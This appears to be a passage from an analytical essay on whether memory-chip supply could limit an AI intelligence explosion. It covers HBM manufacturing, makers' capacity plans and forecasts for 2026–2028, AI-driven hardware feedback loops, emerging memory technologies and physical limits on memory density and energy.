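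The reply that researchers can use smaller experiments applies fairly well to memory, since a test model a tenth the size needs about a tenth of the memory for its parameters. The sceptics' evidence is less relevant to memory because it concerns large training runs, and clusters with enough processors for such runs usually have memory to spare. If a shortage of frontier-scale experiments did stop an explosion, the cause would probably be a lack of processing power.

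A low σ would support a memory cap only if the research that matters were mainly work limited by memory, such as running agents with long contexts or training models on long attempts at a task. Memory would also have to be scarcer than arithmetic for that work. Both conditions are plausible for automated research, but estimates based on training compute don't test either.

In that kind of work, AI researchers also take up memory, so research effort depends on hardware. If they fill half of a company's memory and their experiments fill the rest, doubling their number leaves no room for experiments unless each researcher needs less memory.

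Chip prices could provide a first estimate of how hard developers find memory to replace. The H200 differs from the H100 mostly in its memory, so the extra that developers will pay to use it in research reflects that difficulty.

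## How fast the supply of memory could grow

The argument for a memory cap assumes that AI can't change how fast the supply of memory grows. That is nearly right for the next two or three years, because new factories take about that long to build and existing ones can produce only somewhat more. Over longer periods, supply depends on how much memory makers choose to invest, and perhaps on whether AI can design better memory and help build factories.

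### How factories make HBM

To make HBM, a factory prints DRAM circuits on silicon wafers, then makes vertical holes through the chips and fills them with metal so that data can pass between layers. It thins the chips, stacks them on a base chip and bonds them together. *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Micron stacks 12 to 16 layers, and that each bit of HBM uses factory capacity that could have made about three bits of ordinary memory.

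The vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) take up space on the chip, and every extra manufacturing step can ruin the product. If each layer has a 99% chance of surviving the stacking, 89% of 12-layer stacks will work, but only 85% of 16-layer stacks. Micron says that making one bit of HBM uses capacity that could have made more than three bits of ordinary DRAM, and that this ratio increases with each generation (S&P Global, 2026). Samsung told investors in October 2026 that the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, will have larger chips and many more metal layers (권, 2026).

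Almost all HBM comes from three companies. In *Korea's Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion*, Gray reports that the Korean makers SK hynix and Samsung together had 83% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, and Micron, an American company, had 18% (the figures are rounded).

### What existing factories can still add

The quickest way to make more HBM is to use wafers that would have gone into other products. Suppose a maker processes 100 wafers and uses 25 for HBM. If an HBM wafer yields one unit of memory and an ordinary wafer yields three, the maker produces 25 units of HBM and 225 of ordinary memory. Doubling HBM to 50 units cuts ordinary memory to 150. Converting every wafer would quadruple HBM but leave no ordinary memory for phones, laptops or the servers that AI agents run on. If HBM had to grow 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of compute in new AI chips, that fourfold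 increase would cover only about eighteen months of growth.

The industry has already used part of this reserve. Micron cut back its consumer PC memory in December 2025, and in June 2026 it told investors that the industry was moving factory space from flash to DRAM, according to a transcript on moomoo. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites estimates that data centres will use 50% to 70% of all memory chips made in 2026. Giving data centres the rest would raise their supply by a factor of 1.4 to 2, which covers five to nine months of growth at the same rate.

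Better yields help too, but a maker whose stacks already work 89% of the time can raise output by at most 13% this way. SK hynix has raised its HBM4 yield target after beating the original one, though it gives no percentages. Makers can also move existing plants to a newer process that fits more bits on each wafer. Micron expected its newest process to provide most of its growth in DRAM bits in 2026, but it says each new process now adds less than the one before.

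Customers can also get more bandwidth from the same number of chips by using shorter stacks. SK hynix says some are considering stacks of 8 layers instead of 12. With 1,200 chips, a factory can make 100 tall stacks or 150 short ones, with the same total capacity. A stack's bandwidth depends mainly on its connection to the processor, so the shorter stacks could provide up to 50% more bandwidth in total, if there are enough processors to attach them to.

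### New factories

In July 2026, Samsung's memory chief, Jaejune Kim, said that a new factory takes more than three years to start production, so he expected no large increase in supply before 2028. The remark appears in a Chinese report on the company's earnings call, 董's *三星电话会*. Micron lists long construction times, permits, electricity supply and a shortage of skilled workers among the causes of delay. Converting another chipmaker's plant, an option CSIS describes, may not be much quicker, because tool deliveries and line conversions also take years, according to Howard, a memory analyst at the research firm TechInsights.

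The table shows the three makers' plans and forecasts as of autumn 2026, taken from SK hynix (2026), Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026), The Standard's *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* and Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026).

| Maker | Expansion | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
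| SK hynix | M15X plant at full capacity by the end of 2026; first Yongin plant in full operation in 2027 | shortage until 2030 |
| Samsung | chip investment up 62% in 2026, with another sharp rise in 2027 | tight supply through 2028 |
| Micron | first wafers from new capacity in mid-2027, then a few quarters to have much effect; more factory space from late 2028 | tighter in fiscal 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 |

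Supply jumps when a large plant opens. SK hynix expects to ship about 25% more DRAM in the last quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). The company's M15X plant reaches full capacity that quarter, so SK hynix can't repeat that growth until it opens more production space.

Megaobzor's Russian article *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже* gives forecasts in which Samsung's HBM output rises from 12 billion gigabits in 2026 to 20 billion in 2027, and SK hynix's from 18 billion to 24 billion. Their combined output grows 47%. The article gives the figures in gigabytes, but they must be gigabits, because the combined 2026 output of 30 billion gigabytes would be more than ten times the earlier estimate of all the HBM in AI chips.

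If they make 83% of all HBM, total output will be about 4.5 million terabytes in 2026 and 6.6 million in 2027. AI chips held roughly 2 million terabytes at the end of 2025. If all the new HBM goes into AI chips, the amount in those chips will grow about 3.3-fold in 2026, roughly as fast as before, but only double in 2027. These figures are rough and come from a secondhand source, but they suggest that growth in HBM is about to slow considerably.

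Growth in the memory supply could slow further. SK hynix expects the total DRAM market to grow by about 25% in 2027, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). HBM can grow faster than total DRAM only while it takes a larger share of the wafers or gets more bits from each wafer. At 25% a year, memory would grow about ninefold in ten years, compared with nearly 10,000-fold if it grew 2.5-fold each year.

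Memory supply could grow by more than 25% even though factories take three years to build. If makers had started enough factories in 2023, supply could have multiplied in 2026. But they have to guess demand three years ahead. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year, a factory sized for today's demand opens when demand is about sixteen times as large.

### Why makers are cautious

Memory makers have often overestimated demand. Fortune (2026) describes a recurring cycle in which high prices lead to overinvestment, the extra supply makes prices collapse, and makers then cut back. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*. The market research firm IDC (2026) says makers have learned from those cycles and now deliberately limit output, so supply is "more controlled than constrained".

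Memory makers could afford to build more factories. SK hynix made an operating profit of about $62 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars to $62B* (2026). CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts the cost of a new memory factory at $15 billion to $20 billion, so one quarter's profit would pay for three or four. SK hynix also plans to return about $75 billion to shareholders this year. The very large plants now planned in Korea probably cost more than the CSIS figure, but a lack of money clearly isn't limiting SK hynix.

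Customers are taking on some of the risk. Micron's have committed $32 billion under long-term contracts, mostly as cash deposits. SK hynix is building the outer structures of new factories ahead of schedule, but it will open the clean rooms (the dust-free halls where production takes place) in stages and add tools as demand grows. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, describe this staged approach as a precaution against oversupply. Having the buildings ready could also let SK hynix respond faster if AI research suddenly needed much more memory.

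Expanding memory production requires chipmaking tools. Samsung says tool prices are rising and deliveries are taking longer, so it doubts that higher investment in 2027 will raise output much in 2028 (이, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*).

Memory makers' forecasts deserve some suspicion, since a long shortage is good for their share prices. Samsung's shares fell after it predicted a shorter shortage than SK hynix did. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors worry about a glut. This would give AI developers plenty of cheap memory for a while, but it would discourage the next round of factory building.

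### Can AI speed up hardware?

If AI could improve memory chips or help build factories, faster AI progress would increase the supply of memory. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops, besides the software loop, that could do this. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML, and the resulting chips run better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do all the work of building and running chip factories, including mining the materials.

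| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | many months, to fit new technology into factories and print chips | about 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | years, to build factories | about 80% | about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. Forethought calls the figures very rough, and the probabilities apply only if regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. They are also conditional on full automation, so they can't be used to predict when either loop would start. Forethought expects software to come first and chip production last, partly because robotics has advanced slowly.

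The case for the chip-technology loop rests on past returns to research. Each doubling of hardware research has produced about five doublings in arithmetic per dollar, and the loop needs more than one to accelerate. Memory has improved more slowly. The memory capacity of single chips has doubled every 4 years, while their arithmetic speed has doubled every 2.3 years. If performance per dollar improved at the same rates, and research on memory and arithmetic grew equally fast, then each doubling of research produced about 2.9 doublings in memory per dollar. That is still well above one, but a long-run average may be too optimistic now that each new DRAM process adds less.

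Chip research also needs physical experiments. Suppose a new memory process takes three years to develop, and one of those years is spent waiting for test wafers and installing tools. By Amdahl's law, even unlimited AI could speed up development only threefold unless it also found a way to test less. If each new process fits 30% more bits on a wafer, a threefold speedup would raise growth in bits per wafer from 9% to 30% a year. An intelligence explosion would need larger improvements per process as well as faster research.

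The chip-production loop could eventually grow much faster, because factories and robots can make more factories and robots. Its growth rate depends on how long construction takes and how much capacity each generation adds.

| Time to build a generation | Yearly growth if each generation doubles capacity | Yearly growth if each multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | ×1.26 | ×2.15 |
| 1 year | ×2 | ×10 |
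| 3 months | ×16 | ×10,000 |

With today's construction times, even a tenfold expansion every generation would be slower than the recent growth of AI compute. The loop becomes explosive only if AI greatly shortens construction. To argue that extreme speed is possible in theory, Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, in days. It concedes that machines might take longer to make general-purpose chips. The example shows that physics allows complex information-processing matter to copy itself quickly, but we can learn little from it about how to pour concrete or calibrate a printing tool faster.

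Chipmaking tools make the problem harder because they have their own supply chains. The most advanced chip-printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes them. Robots could assemble a factory sooner than they could take over the supply chain behind these machines. Forethought replies that the fastest parts of the loop would be automated first, and that the resulting AI would then find ways to shorten the slow ones. That is plausible, but it requires the software loop to make a lot of progress with existing memory. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, and the hardware loops start slowly before becoming extremely fast.

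### New kinds of memory

Better designs could also raise supply without more factory space. Today's DRAM uses a cell with an area of 6F², where F is the width of the smallest feature on the chip. SK hynix is developing a 4F² cell, which would fit up to 50% more cells into the same area. It is also working on three-dimensional DRAM, which would have many layers of cells on one chip, whereas HBM stacks finished chips. SK hynix already makes flash memory with 321 layers of cells. Layering DRAM is harder because each cell has to hold enough charge to be read reliably, and engineers have to form the cells evenly through a tall structure. SK hynix hasn't published production dates or performance figures for either DRAM design.

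High-bandwidth flash would stack flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM, with far more capacity per stack. SK hynix lists it as a medium- to long-term plan. Flash is slow to start returning data and wears out after many writes, so it suits a model's parameters better than its contexts, which change constantly. In the earlier B200 example, moving the parameters to flash would free 100 gigabytes of HBM and raise the number of contexts from 40 to 90, provided the flash could supply parameters fast enough. For a million AI researchers with contexts of a million tokens, moving the parameters would free only about 2% of the memory, because many researchers share each copy of the model.

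Optical links send data as light through glass fibre. Data centres already use them between racks, and engineers want to bring them up to the processor, where they could carry more data over longer distances for less energy. Mass production requires cheap ways to align the fibres and lasers that can withstand the heat of a nearby chip. The links would let chips share memory across a larger cluster, but they wouldn't add memory. They also wouldn't reduce latency much, since light in fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

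A gram of DNA would hold about 200 million gigabytes at the densities researchers have reached with small samples. But in 2019, an automated system from Microsoft and the University of Washington took 21 hours to write and read back the word "hello", which is five bytes. Making DNA with a chosen sequence is also expensive. DNA might one day replace tape for archives, but disks already provide far more storage than text-based AI research needs.

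### Physical ceilings

Even if engineers overcame all these problems, physics would limit how much memory a given amount of matter could provide. Ignatchenko (2012), in *2^256 Bytes of Memory is More than Anyone Would Ever Get*, notes that a cubic centimetre of silicon contains about 5×10^22 atoms. At one atom per bit, a kilogram of silicon could hold about 2×10^25 bits. An HBM stack holds 36 gigabytes and weighs roughly 0.2 grams, so a kilogram of stacks holds about 10^15 bits.

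The ultimate limits are much higher. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could hold at most about 10^31 bits, using the thermodynamics of matter converted entirely into energy. The Bekenstein bound is more general and looser. It limits the information in a sphere of radius R metres and mass m kilograms to

2.6×10^43 × m × R bits

or about 10^42 bits for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere. Nobody has any idea how to build a memory close to either limit.

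Energy also limits computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3×10^−21 joules at room temperature. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts and does 4,500 trillion operations a second, or about 2×10^−13 joules per operation. If an operation has to erase 100 bits, the chip uses nearly a million times the minimum energy, in line with Forethought's estimate for chip technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle use less than this minimum.

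Reading a bit from HBM takes a few picojoules, about a billion times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle sets for erasing one. The principle sets no minimum for moving a bit, so data movement has a lot of room to become more efficient.

| Limit | Present hardware | Ceiling | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One atom per bit, for a kilogram of memory | 10^15 bits | 10^25 bits | 10 orders of magnitude |
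| Thermodynamic limit, for a kilogram in a litre | 10^15 bits | 10^31 bits | 16 |
| Bekenstein bound, for the same kilogram | 10^15 bits | 10^42 bits | 27 |
| Landauer's limit, for one operation | 2×10^−13 joules | 3×10^−19 joules | 6 |
| Speed of light, for a message between neighbouring chips | 1 microsecond | 5 nanoseconds | 2 |

The speed of light is by far the closest of these limits, and it can affect the pace of an explosion because it sets a minimum generation time. The others mostly determine how far growth could eventually go. If memory per kilogram grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take about 25 years to reach one atom per bit. Until then, growth could look the same whether the final limit was one atom per bit or the Bekenstein bound.
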